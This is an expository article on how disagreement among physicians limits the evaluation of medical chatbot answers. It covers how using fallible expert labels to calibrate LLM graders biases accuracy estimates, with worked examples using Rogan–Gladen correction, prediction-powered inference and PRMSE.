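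Physicians disagreed more on borderline answers. Borgohain and Mariathas used the average pass rate as a proxy for an answer's quality, and found that physicians split on 38.5% of cases where the rate was below 50% and on 1.9% where it was above 94%. Part of this difference would appear even if physicians judged at random. Two physicians who each had a 50% chance of passing an answer would split half the time, and with a 95% chance they would split 9.5% of the time. The effect remained when the researchers left each case out of its own quality estimate, but it then explained only about 3% of the variance.

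For 8,526 cases, a separate group of physicians had already agreed on what kind of uncertainty the patient's question involved. They labeled the uncertainty "reducible" if the question left out relevant facts or was ambiguously worded, and "irreducible" if the only uncertainty was that the medicine itself is unsettled.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
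|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of a split are the share of cases that split divided by the share that don't. The odds are 28/72, or about 0.39, for questions with reducible uncertainty and about 0.15 for questions without it, which gives the odds ratio of 2.55. That ratio covers missing facts and ambiguous wording together. A different set of labels, on 3,230 cases, recorded only whether the question gave enough context, and the odds ratio there was 1.56.

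Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that supplying the missing information could reduce disagreement. This is plausible, but the reported comparison is observational and doesn't adjust for the criterion. Physicians may have judged vague questions against criteria that are harder to apply. Cases about seeking more context had the highest split rate of any group in the benchmark, at 30%. A better test would add the missing facts to a random half of the vague questions and ask new physicians to judge the answers.

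The result for irreducible uncertainty also shows less than it seems to. The interval runs from 0.82 to 1.25, which rules out a large effect but not a small one. More importantly, physicians can be unsure about a medical question and still agree on how to grade the chatbot's answer. If trials of a treatment conflict, they may all want the chatbot to say so, and they can all see whether it did.

Reducible uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement, and the paper infers from this and similar results that most disagreement would remain however well people wrote the questions. That doesn't quite follow, because even someone who knew exactly how contentious a case was couldn't fully predict whether two physicians would disagree about it. Suppose physicians have a 10% chance of disagreeing on half of all cases and a 34% chance on the other half, and a test perfectly identifies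 which half a case belongs to. The test would explain only about 8% of the variance, although disagreement is more than three times as common in the second half. A cause of disagreement can therefore explain little of the variance and still be well worth removing.

### Agreement on other panels

Many studies of graders report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "accept" and "reject". The F1 score for "accept" is twice the number of outputs that both raters accept, divided by the two raters' total acceptances. The score for "reject" is calculated the same way. Averaging the two gives the rarer verdict as much weight as the common one. For the vendor's table of 200 answers, the scores are 0.93 for "accept" and 0.67 for "reject", so macro-F1 is 0.80, while the agreement rate is 88%.

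*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li et al., 2026) compared two separate groups of physicians in China. The first had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, and the second had 45, nearly all of them attending physicians, who are more senior. Both groups judged the same answers from 11 models to 250 clinical cases, with 30 criteria per case, for a total of 82,500 shared decisions. The groups were about equally lenient, marking 51.0% and 54.3% of criteria "met". Macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's answers to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's.

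The researchers found that the answers that caused the most trouble were often plausible overall but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. This fits the HealthBench finding about borderline answers. But the range across models is hard to interpret, because different physicians judged different models. The second group used between 21 and 31 physicians on each of the four models with the highest agreement, and at most 12 on each of the others. A few unusual physicians have more influence on a small panel, which could explain some of the difference.

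Physicians disagree even when answers are only a word or two long. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, used gap-filling questions from flashcards that German medical students study. Ten physicians independently judged five models' answers to 200 questions as correct or incorrect, with a sample answer in view. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time. Average kappa ranged from 0.555 to 0.656 depending on which model had answered, with a mean of 0.612.

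This is considerably higher than the 0.38 for HealthBench, as expected when the answers are short and physicians have a sample answer to compare them with. Still, the physicians might well have agreed less if they had been required to judge every answer. They could abstain when they lacked the expertise, and the calculation left out those cases. On the hardest questions in the full set of 3,800, the median physician abstained 13.7% of the time.

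Experts also disagree in medical practice, and the older figures that Borgohain and Mariathas collect from it are no more reassuring than those for judging chatbots. Pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia. In the field trials for the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, the kappa for major depression was 0.28.

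This disagreement also occurs outside medicine. ChaosNLI is a dataset of 3,113 pairs of sentences, for each of which 100 non-experts decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. No expert panel comes close to that size, and 100 labels per pair are enough to check whether a split is stable. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, divided the labels for each pair into two halves of 50 and compared the share of each answer. On average, about 8% of the labels in one half would have had to change to match the other. So if 30 people in one half call a pair a contradiction, roughly 30 in the other half will too. A language model's predictions of the shares were off by about three times as much, although it reported an average confidence above 90 out of 100.

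### Three readings of disagreement

These figures show how often experts disagree but not what a disagreement means. Researchers have interpreted it in three main ways, and the vendor would handle a split vote differently under each.

On the traditional view, an answer is either acceptable or not, so when experts disagree, someone has made a mistake. For example, one physician may know about a new dosing guideline that another doesn't. On this view, the majority verdict is a reasonable estimate of the truth, and adding physicians improves it, though it won't correct errors they share. The pathologists who contradicted their own earlier diagnoses are good evidence that some disagreement is error, because the slide hadn't changed and at least one of the two diagnoses had to be wrong.

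Alternatively, the physicians may agree entirely about the medicine and disagree only because a criterion is vague or a fact is missing. Rewriting the criterion or supplying the fact would then address the problem, while adding physicians would only measure more precisely how people interpret a vague instruction. The HealthBench result on reducible uncertainty supports this explanation. The criterion's small share of the variance in disagreement is consistent with it, because a small share shows only that the criteria split physicians about equally often. If all the criteria were equally vague, the share would be close to zero.

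Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, give a rough idea of how much clearer instructions might help. They needed to grade how serious it would be for a clinical note to omit various facts. Two language models grading without written guidance agreed with a kappa of 0.177, while two using a written rubric reached 0.662. The second pair came from different developers and graded a different set of facts, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the rubric, and agreement between models may not predict agreement between physicians. Two clinicians later used the rubric on 32 findings and never differed from the reference grade by more than one level, but each graded different findings, so this doesn't measure their agreement with each other.

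Clearer criteria can leave serious errors unpenalized if they achieve agreement by narrowing the question. Physicians rarely disagree about whether an answer "mentions the maximum daily dose", but an answer can meet that criterion and still recommend a dangerous drug. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted medical errors into answers to questions from HealthBench and two other benchmarks. The altered answers often scored the same as the originals on the rubrics, particularly when the rubric writers could not have foreseen the error.

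The researchers also asked clinical reviewers, two for each of 117 altered answers, whether the error would change a diagnosis or a patient's treatment, which is much closer to what the doctor on the hospital's board wants to know. The reviewers said yes 80.3% of the time, and the two agreed on 69.2% of the answers. Random answers with the same share of yeses would have agreed on 68.4%, so kappa was about 0.03. Kappa tends to be low when one verdict dominates, and the researchers had deliberately chosen serious errors. Even so, the reviewers did not reliably agree on which errors were harmless.

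The remaining explanation is that more than one verdict can be legitimate. Two physicians may read the same answer carefully, understand the criterion the same way, and still disagree about whether mild chest pain justifies a trip to hospital, because one tolerates more risk. Borgohain and Mariathas trace this view through several papers on labelling. Aroyo and Welty (2015) challenged the assumption that each item has a single true label, and attributed disagreement to ambiguous content, incomplete guidelines and differences between labellers. Plank (2022) treated variation in labels as a property of the task that is worth studying, and Basile and colleagues (2021) argued that evaluators should model disagreement rather than force a consensus. If this view is right, the correct reference for some answers is a proportion, such as "70% of physicians would accept this", rather than a single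 verdict.

The HealthBench data don't show how common such cases are. The result for irreducible uncertainty counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which physicians disagree wherever medicine has no settled answer. It doesn't test the effect of differences in risk tolerance, which HealthBench lists among the likely causes of disagreement.

The stable proportions in ChaosNLI might look like proof of legitimate plurality, but they are also consistent with error. A 70–30 split could mean that 70% of people firmly hold one view and 30% firmly hold another. It could equally mean that everyone is unsure and picks the first option 70% of the time. Both would give the same shares in each half of the sample. Lail makes the general point for numerical scores. The variance of a single label is

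*τ*² + *σ*²

where *τ*² is the variance between people's settled opinions and *σ*² is the average variance of one person's repeated ratings. With one label per person per item, only the sum is observable.

The vendor could estimate the two separately by asking the same physicians to judge some answers again a few weeks later. Where they contradict themselves, the disagreement is at least partly error or indecision. The vendor could then supply missing facts, tighten the wording and ask again. Disagreement that persists through both steps, among physicians who keep their verdicts and can give reasons, is the most likely to be legitimate plurality. Someone would still need to check those reasons, because some physicians may be firmly holding to a factual mistake.

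### Agreement between experts as a ceiling

Developers often argue that a grader is as good as can be expected if it agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In HealthBench, agreement between physicians and agreement between a model and physicians both ranged from 55% to 75%. GPT-4.1, as the grader, had a macro-F1 of 0.709, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that disagreement among the physicians limits how high a grader can score.

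The labels cap how often a grader can match experts, but the cap is higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other. Two physicians split on 22.5% of HealthBench cases, so they agree about 78% of the time. A grader can match both physicians when they agree and only one when they split, so it could in principle match up to about 89% of the individual verdicts.

The gap exists because agreement between two experts suffers from the mistakes of both. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time and nobody's errors are related:

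| Rater | Agreement with one expert | Agreement with the majority of three other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert, 80% right | 68% | 74% |
| Grader, 80% right | 68% | 74% |
| Grader, 90% right | 74% | 82% |
| Grader, always right | 80% | 90% |

In this example, a grader that agrees with single experts 68% of the time is as good as one expert, and it could still improve a great deal.

A grader has already passed the supposed ceiling, which is how well experts agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts and tested it on the 82,500 decisions that two groups of physicians had both made. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.844 against the first group and 0.808 against the second, while the groups averaged 0.772 against each other. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 0.772 is an average over 11 models' answers, but the gap is large.

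This doesn't mean the small model is a better judge of medicine than the physicians. If 70% of physicians would accept an answer, two physicians picked at random agree on it 58% of the time. A grader that always gives the more popular verdict agrees with a random physician 70% of the time, even if that verdict is wrong. The training also held out models rather than cases, so the grader's training data may have included physicians' judgments of other models' answers on the same criteria.

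The choice of reference can make a grader look better or worse than the experts. In the table above, a grader exactly as good as an expert agrees with a majority 74% of the time, while experts agree with each other 68% of the time, so comparing those two figures would make the grader seem superior. Philipp and colleagues avoided this by comparing each physician with the consensus of the other nine, which raised the physicians' average kappa from 0.612 to 0.709. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.694 against the consensus of all ten, slightly below the physicians on this fairer comparison. It would have appeared to beat them if its score had been compared with 0.612.

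*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese benchmark in which every criterion that makes a medical claim links to a passage in a guideline or similar source. Three senior physicians and an AI grader judged 1,296 criteria on the same set of answers. The grader had a macro-F1 of 0.930, and the physicians averaged 0.904. Both figures are far higher than those for HealthBench or ClinConsensus, perhaps because physicians had broken the criteria down into small, specific claims.

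The two figures use different references. The researchers compared the grader with the majority vote of the three physicians, but they compared each physician with the other two or, where those two disagreed, with a fourth.

Suppose, for example, that the three physicians split two to one on a criterion. The outvoted physician always counts as wrong, because the other two agree. Each physician in the majority is compared with two physicians who disagree, so the fourth physician decides. If the fourth sides with the majority, the split adds one error to the physicians' record. If the fourth sides with the outvoted physician, it adds three. The grader's reference never involves the fourth physician.

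The physicians' average error rate was 7.7%, and the grader's was 5.5%. If the fourth physician had sided with the outvoted colleague in a fifth of the splits, the physicians' error rate against the grader's own reference would have been 7.7%/1.4, or 5.5%, erasing the grader's apparent lead. A fifth is not implausible for criteria that had already divided three senior physicians. This comparison isn't fair either, because it scores each physician against a majority that includes their own vote. A fairer comparison would score the grader against the same three references used for the physicians and average the results.

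Zhao and colleagues describe the grader's overall agreement as similar to the physicians'. The grader scored higher on two stages of reasoning, matching evidence to a case and applying it, but they state that this does not indicate an advantage, because the criteria for those stages were ambiguous. Physicians agreed least on applying evidence, where their individual kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69.

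The rule for accepting the grader also shows a problem with using human agreement as the standard. The grader passed if its macro-F1 was no lower than the bottom quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval included the physicians' average score. The first condition is easier to meet when one physician does badly, and the second is easier to meet when a small sample widens the interval. A vendor using this rule would therefore have an incentive to recruit careless physicians and label few answers.

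A grader can also agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other and still make different mistakes. The grader in this study scored higher than the physicians on average at five of the six stages. The exception was detecting critical errors, such as altered test results or misused thresholds, where it scored 0.906 and they scored 0.930. The difference is well within the margin of error, but this is the stage a hospital would care about most. In the German study, five graders marked their own model's answers, and four of them marked more generously than graders from other model families, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The two graders closest to the physicians never abstained, however hard the question. A hospital that replaced one of its three physicians with such a grader might see the same agreement rate but lose its only sign that some answers were beyond the panel's expertise.

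## How errors in the reference pass into the grader's calibration

The vendor's grader accepted 80% of the chatbot's answers, and correcting for the grader's errors lowered this to about 73%. That correction treated the physicians' 200 labels as true, but physicians often disagree about answers like these, so some of the labels are probably wrong. Those mistakes change the corrected figure in ways that are easy to miss.

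### Correcting the acceptance rate

Let *θ* be the true share of acceptable outputs, *s* the grader's sensitivity and *α* its false-acceptance rate, which is one minus its specificity. The equation that gave the vendor's 73% then takes the general form

*q* = *sθ* + *α*(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*q* − *α*)/(*s* − *α*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, *s* − *α*, is Youden's *J*, which measures how well the grader separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. If the grader accepts both kinds equally often, *J* is zero and the grader's verdicts carry no information about *θ*.

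Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the estimator to graders and worked out how uncertain the result is. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the same approximation:

Var(*θ*) ≈ [*q*(1 − *q*)/*M* + *θ*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *θ*)²*α*(1 − *α*)/*n*₀] / (*s* − *α*)²

Here *M* is the number of outputs that only the grader has judged, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of labelled outputs that the experts accepted and rejected. The first term shrinks as the grader judges more outputs. The other two shrink only as experts label more. For the vendor, the three terms are:

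| Source of uncertainty | Number of answers | Standard error from this source alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's acceptance rate | 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| Grader's sensitivity | 160 | 2.3 points |
| Grader's false-acceptance rate | 40 | 3.8 points |
| All three together | | 5.0 points |

The 95% interval is therefore about 63% to 83%. Running the grader on a million more answers would reduce the standard error only to 4.5 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 40 answers the physicians rejected.

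The corrected interval is wide, but reporting the raw rate is worse. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 judging 1,000 outputs, with 200 labels for calibration. Intervals around the raw acceptance rate almost never contained the true rate *θ*, except at a few values of *θ* where false acceptances and false rejections happened to cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

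Unlike the correction, prediction-powered inference uses the panel's 80% acceptance rate on the labelled answers. The grader accepted 84% of those answers, four points more than the panel, so the method subtracts four points from the grader's 80% acceptance rate on the new answers and gets 76%. The standard error is only about 2.7 points. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples.

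Subtracting four points requires a stronger assumption, that the labelled answers contain the same mix of good and bad as the new ones. The Rogan–Gladen estimator needs only *s* and *α* to stay the same. Lee and colleagues tested this by fixing the true share at 50% in the new data and varying it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. Prediction-powered inference became biased and the Rogan–Gladen estimator did not, so the latter seems the natural choice for calibrating a grader once and using it on many models.

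### A perfect grader checked by fallible experts

Lee and colleagues assume in a footnote that human disagreement is "absent or resolved by a predefined protocol", and they treat the human verdict as the truth. Chen and colleagues do the same. But a label can still be wrong after a protocol has resolved the disagreement, as the majority votes of three physicians showed.

To see what happens without the assumption, suppose that 800 of 1,000 outputs are acceptable. Suppose also that the experts' labels have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, that their errors are random, and that the grader labels every output correctly.

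| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable (grader accepts) | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Unacceptable (grader rejects) | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Measured against the labels, the grader's sensitivity is 720/740, or 0.973, its specificity is 180/260, or 0.692, and kappa is 0.72. A reader would conclude that the grader passes almost a third of bad outputs, when it passes none. Specificity falls further below 1 than sensitivity because good outputs are four times as common as bad ones, so the good outputs that experts reject by mistake make up a large part of all their rejections.

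The vendor now corrects the grader's acceptance rate of 0.80, using an apparent false-acceptance rate of 80/260, or 0.308:

(0.80 − 0.308)/(0.973 − 0.308) = 0.74

The raw reading was exactly right, and the correction lowered it by six points to 0.74, the share of outputs that the experts accepted. Calibrating a grader on a set of outputs and applying the correction to the same mix always returns the labellers' own acceptance rate. Here that rate is six points too low because the experts wrongly rejected 80 outputs and wrongly accepted 20.

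More labels don't help. With unlimited grading, typical 95% intervals would be:

| Expert labels | Interval around the corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 68% to 80% |
| 2,000 | 72% to 76% |
| 20,000 | 73.4% to 74.6% |

With 200 labels, the interval is wide enough that it often includes the true 80%. With 20,000, it is narrow and wrong.

Errors in the reference labels also affect tests that certify a model. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a procedure that estimates a grader's error rates on a small labelled sample and uses them in a hypothesis test to control how often an unsafe or inadequate model passes. That guarantee depends on how the labels define adequacy. If the experts accept outputs they should reject, the real risk of false certification could be well above the stated one.

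The 74% is defensible because Lee and colleagues define the true accuracy "with respect to human judgment", and these experts would accept 74% of the outputs. Under that definition, the estimate is unbiased. A vendor could honestly print the figure, but the doctor on the hospital's board would want to know that it means the share of outputs these experts would accept.

### Carrying a calibration to another model

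The defence fails once the vendor reuses the calibration. Suppose the next version of the chatbot gives acceptable answers 95% of the time. The perfect grader accepts 95%, and the old calibration converts this to (0.95 − 0.308)/(0.973 − 0.308), or 96.5%. This is higher than both the true rate and the 86% that the experts would report if they accepted 90% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones.

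| True share acceptable | Perfect grader's raw rate | Experts would report | "Corrected" rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 80% | 80% | 74% | 74% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 96.5% |

Dividing by 0.665 also makes the corrected column exaggerate differences between models by 50%. The real improvement from 80% to 95% is 15 points, but the experts would measure it as 12 and the vendor would report it as 22.5.

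This happens because 0.973 and 0.692 depend both on the grader and on how many good outputs there are for the experts to reject by mistake. On the new chatbot, the same perfect grader and the same experts would produce an apparent sensitivity of 0.994 and an apparent specificity of 0.32. Lee and colleagues' result about changing mixes requires *s* and *α* to stay fixed. A grader's true rates might well do so, but its rates against fallible labels generally won't, and the estimator then loses the property that made it preferable to prediction-powered inference.

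A grader's true rates can also differ between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, so expert error played no part. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. A grader read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the right option. Fiedler calibrated the grader on Qwen's answers and used that calibration for both models, as a company might when comparing a new model with one whose answers it has already labeled.

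On biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, the shared calibration put Gemma 33 points *behind*, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The grader had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and the shared calibration counted the difference as Gemma's failure. In the notation above, using model B's calibration for model A produces an error of

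[*θ*ₐ(*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ) + (1 − *θ*ₐ)(*α*ₐ − *α*ᵦ)] / (*s*ᵦ − *α*ᵦ)

in A's estimated accuracy, where *a* and *β* mark the two models. The small denominator, 0.38 here, makes a moderate mismatch into a large error.

Calibrating separately on each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to be useful. A refined version of prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model did better. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 15 points, and its interval excluded the true 4.8. Fiedler also shows that forcing this method to share a calibration across models turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator, so switching methods does not avoid the need for new labels.

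Fiedler proposes that evaluators report *J* for each model and the difference in *J* between models, with intervals. Evaluators would then have clearly seen the problem in biology, where the difference was 0.29 and its interval was far from zero. But an interval that includes zero does not rule out a problem. In mathematics the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared calibration still put Gemma 9 points behind when the models were practically tied.

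When the labels come from experts, the same check can also mislead an evaluator about the cause of a gap. In the invented example, the perfect grader's apparent *J* is 0.67 on the first chatbot and 0.32 on the second. That gap is larger than the one Fiedler found in biology, and an evaluator would probably blame the grader for treating the two chatbots differently, although the gap comes entirely from the experts' errors.

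### If the experts' error rates are known

Choi and colleagues treat the experts as one more imperfect instrument. If the experts have sensitivity *s*ₕ and false-acceptance rate *α*ₕ, the share they accept is

*r* = *s*ₕ*θ* + *α*ₕ(1 − *θ*)

and the earlier algebra recovers *θ* = (*r* − *α*ₕ)/(*s*ₕ − *α*ₕ). In the example, (0.74 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) gives the correct 0.80.

Recovering the grader's own error rates requires a further assumption, conditional independence. Among truly acceptable outputs, the grader must be no more likely to err where the experts erred than where they were right, and the same must hold among truly unacceptable outputs. The experts and the grader will still agree most of the time, because both are usually right.

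Let *A* be the share of all outputs that are acceptable and that the grader accepts (*sθ*), and *B* the share that are unacceptable and that it accepts anyway (*α*(1 − *θ*)). Under conditional independence:

- grader and experts both accept: *s*ₕ*A* + *α*ₕ*B*
- grader accepts, experts reject: (1 − *s*ₕ)*A* + (1 − *α*ₕ)*B*

In the example, these shares are 0.72 and 0.08. Solving the two equations gives corrected values of *A* = 0.80 and *B* = 0, so the grader accepts every acceptable output and no unacceptable one.

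Medical statisticians have used this kind of correction for decades. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares three versions, all of which require conditional independence and known error rates for the reference. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives formulas that start from the counts. These formulas recover the true counts of 800 and 200 from the experts' 740 acceptances and 260 rejections.

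The obvious difficulty is knowing that the experts are right 90% of the time. The same 74% acceptance rate is compatible with very different truths:

| Assumed sensitivity and specificity of the experts | Implied share acceptable |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 74% |
| 0.95 | 77% |
| 0.90 | 80% |
| 0.85 | 84% |
| 0.80 | 90% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that a single label per output cannot in general determine *θ* when the experts' reliability is unknown. They suggest repeated labels or labels that other experts have adjudicated.

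Even a trustworthy set of adjudicated labels adds uncertainty. Suppose the vendor estimates the experts' error rates from 100 outputs known to be acceptable and 100 known not to be. If 200 further outputs have ordinary expert labels, the corrected 80% has a standard error of about 5 points. With unlimited ordinary labels, the standard error would still be 3.1 points, because the experts' error rates are themselves estimates. Reporting the corrected 80% with this uncertainty is still better than reporting the uncorrected 74% with almost none.

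### Errors that experts and grader share

The perfect grader agreed with the experts on 90% of outputs. A grader that copies every expert verdict, including the mistakes, is right on only 90% of outputs, but it agrees with the experts on 100% of them, and its kappa, apparent sensitivity and apparent specificity are all 1. A vendor who chose between the two by agreement would pick the less accurate grader.

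No real grader copies experts perfectly, but many probably share some of their errors. Experts and graders may both have learned from the same outdated guideline, or may both overrate confident prose. Developers also train graders directly on expert verdicts, as Zheng and colleagues did with verdicts from physicians in China. This training rewards a grader for predicting the experts' mistakes as much as their correct judgements.

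A larger example comes from medicine. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* constructs a hypothetical case in which the reference test detects half of infected patients and a new test detects 80%. Comparing the two tests gives the new test's sensitivity correctly as 80% if their errors are independent, but if their results among infected patients have a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%. This happens because the new test disproportionately misses the patients the reference also misses, and those patients are left out of the sensitivity calculation because the reference has classified them as healthy.

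Independent expert errors tend to make a grader look worse than it is. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* found the same effect for medical tests where both the test and the reference depend on unreliable expert readings. Errors that the experts share with the grader make the grader look better than it is.

Knowing the experts' error rates doesn't solve the problem of shared errors, because the correction assumes conditional independence. For the copier, the correction gives a sensitivity of 1.04 and a false-acceptance rate of −0.46. Both values are impossible, so the vendor would notice. But if a grader shares only some of the experts' errors, the problem can go undetected. Suppose the experts are the same and a grader accepts 90% of acceptable outputs and 60 of the 200 unacceptable ones, a false-acceptance rate of 30%. Suppose also that its mistakes on acceptable outputs are independent of the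 experts'.

| Of the 20 bad outputs that experts accept, the grader accepts | False-acceptance rate after correction | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (independent errors) | 30% | 30% |
| 20 (shared errors) | 21% | 30% |

The 21% figure would not look suspicious, so the hospital would believe that the grader catches almost four in five bad answers when it actually catches seven in ten. The answers it misses would include all those that the physicians also miss.

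Comparisons between graders are safer than absolute claims if every grader shares the experts' errors to a similar degree. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which an imperfect reference caused little bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities. The bias was strong only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other test's did not. A vendor faces this situation when it compares a grader trained on the physicians' labels with one that was not.

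### Scores instead of verdicts

When experts give marks, their random errors weaken the correlation between their marks and the grader's. Suppose each expert's mark is

*H* = *T* + *e*

where *T* is the "true score", the average mark that an unlimited number of such experts would give, and *e* is a random error. The reliability of a mark is the variance of *T* divided by the variance of *H*. If two experts are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the correlation between their marks equals this reliability. The grader's correlation with one expert is then its correlation with *T* multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If experts correlate at 0.65 with each other, a grader that gives the exact true score will correlate at only √0.65, or 0.81, with any one of them.

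*Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) uses simulated data to show how errors in human ratings affect the evaluation of automated essay scoring. The simulation created true scores for 10,000 responses, then added random errors to produce the scores of 200 human raters and 25 automated systems. One good system's scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true scores. The same scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the average of two raters who agreed poorly (a correlation of 0.4 with each other), and 0.86 with the average of two who agreed well (0.8).

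Researchers often try to allow for error in the human scores by subtracting the human–machine correlation from the human–human correlation. For the same system, that difference ranged from −0.05 to −0.30 depending on the raters. When Loukina and colleagues assigned different pairs of raters to different systems, as happens when research groups use different datasets, some nearly perfect systems ranked below some medium ones on this measure.

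They recommend the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE, which the educational psychologist's usual notation writes as

PRMSE = 1 − E[(*T* − *S*)²]/Var(*T*)

where *S* is the automated score. A value of 1 means that the system predicts the true score perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than giving every response the average mark.

Nobody observes *T*, but two independent marks on the same responses are enough to estimate both quantities in the formula. Suppose two experts mark a set of research reports out of 100. Their marks differ by a mean square of 128. Each expert contributes half of this, so the error variance of a single mark is 64, and the error variance of the two experts' average is 32. Suppose also that the covariance of their marks is 100. Independent errors don't contribute to a covariance, so this estimates the variance of *T*. If the grader's mark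 differs from the experts' average by a mean square of 57, then 32 of that is the experts' error and 25 is the grader's:

PRMSE = 1 − (57 − 32)/100 = 0.75

Without the adjustment, the grader would appear to explain only 1 − 57/132, or 57%, of the variance. RSMTool, scoring software from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), performs the same subtraction and can handle responses with different numbers of raters.

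*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) used PRMSE to evaluate language models that mark schoolwork. PRMSE supplemented weighted kappa, which penalises every departure from the human score, even when the human erred. PRMSE can't be estimated from a dataset with a single mark per response, which probably rules out many existing datasets. Casabianca et al., in a research memorandum for ETS, also note that there is no widely accepted criterion for how large PRMSE must be before a system is put into use.

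PRMSE removes only random error. Loukina and colleagues assumed a rating process that keeps individual raters' biases from accumulating, and defined the true score, *T*, as the average score raters would give. If all experts add ten marks for confident prose, *T* includes those marks. A grader that shares this bias would then score better on PRMSE than an otherwise identical grader that correctly ignores how confident the prose sounds.

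### What calibration buys in labels

Developers calibrate graders largely to save experts' time, so a useful comparison is a direct audit, in which experts label a random sample of outputs and the vendor reports the share they accept. If the vendor's 200 labelled answers were a random sample, a direct audit would give an acceptance rate of 80% with a standard error of 2.8 points. Using the same labels to calibrate the grader gave a standard error of 5.0 points. With prediction-powered inference, the standard error was 2.7 points, barely lower than without the grader.

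Choi and colleagues measure the saving as the number of labels that a direct audit needs divided by the number that calibration needs for the same precision. With unlimited grading at no cost, the ratio is

*η* = *θ*(1 − *θ*)(*s* − *α*)² / [*θ*√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − *θ*)√(*α*(1 − *α*))]²

Calibration saves labels only if *η* is above 1. For the vendor's grader it is 0.70.

This figure favors the grader, because it assumes the vendor can choose how many accepted and rejected answers to label. The best split of 200 labels would be about 109 accepted answers and 91 rejected ones. But the physicians reject only one answer in five, so finding 91 rejections would mean labelling about 455 answers. A direct audit of 455 answers would have a standard error of 1.9 points. Choi and colleagues leave this extra labelling out of their comparison.

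Eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, which gave 56 pairs of grader and graded model. Only 6 pairs had a ratio above 1. The highest ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 grading Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. On MMMU-Pro, which adds images to the questions, no pair had a ratio above 1.

Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but the ratio was 0.25, so calibrating the grader would take four times as many labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a grader that accepted every answer would have been about 81% accurate, with a *J* of zero. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to save labels by using AI graders on frontier models, because most of those models' answers are acceptable and the grader has to find the rare failures.

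Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. None of the seven graders they tested would have beaten human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for graders, GPT-4.1-mini already did. Their condition shows how quickly the requirement rises for a grader whose sensitivity and specificity are equal:

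| True share acceptable | Sensitivity and specificity needed to beat a direct audit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 95% | 96% |

These comparisons concern only the Rogan–Gladen correction and the estimation of one overall rate. A company may still need a grader to screen every answer before a patient sees it, which an audit of 200 answers cannot do. Choi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with exact keys, so the result could be better or worse for open-ended outputs.

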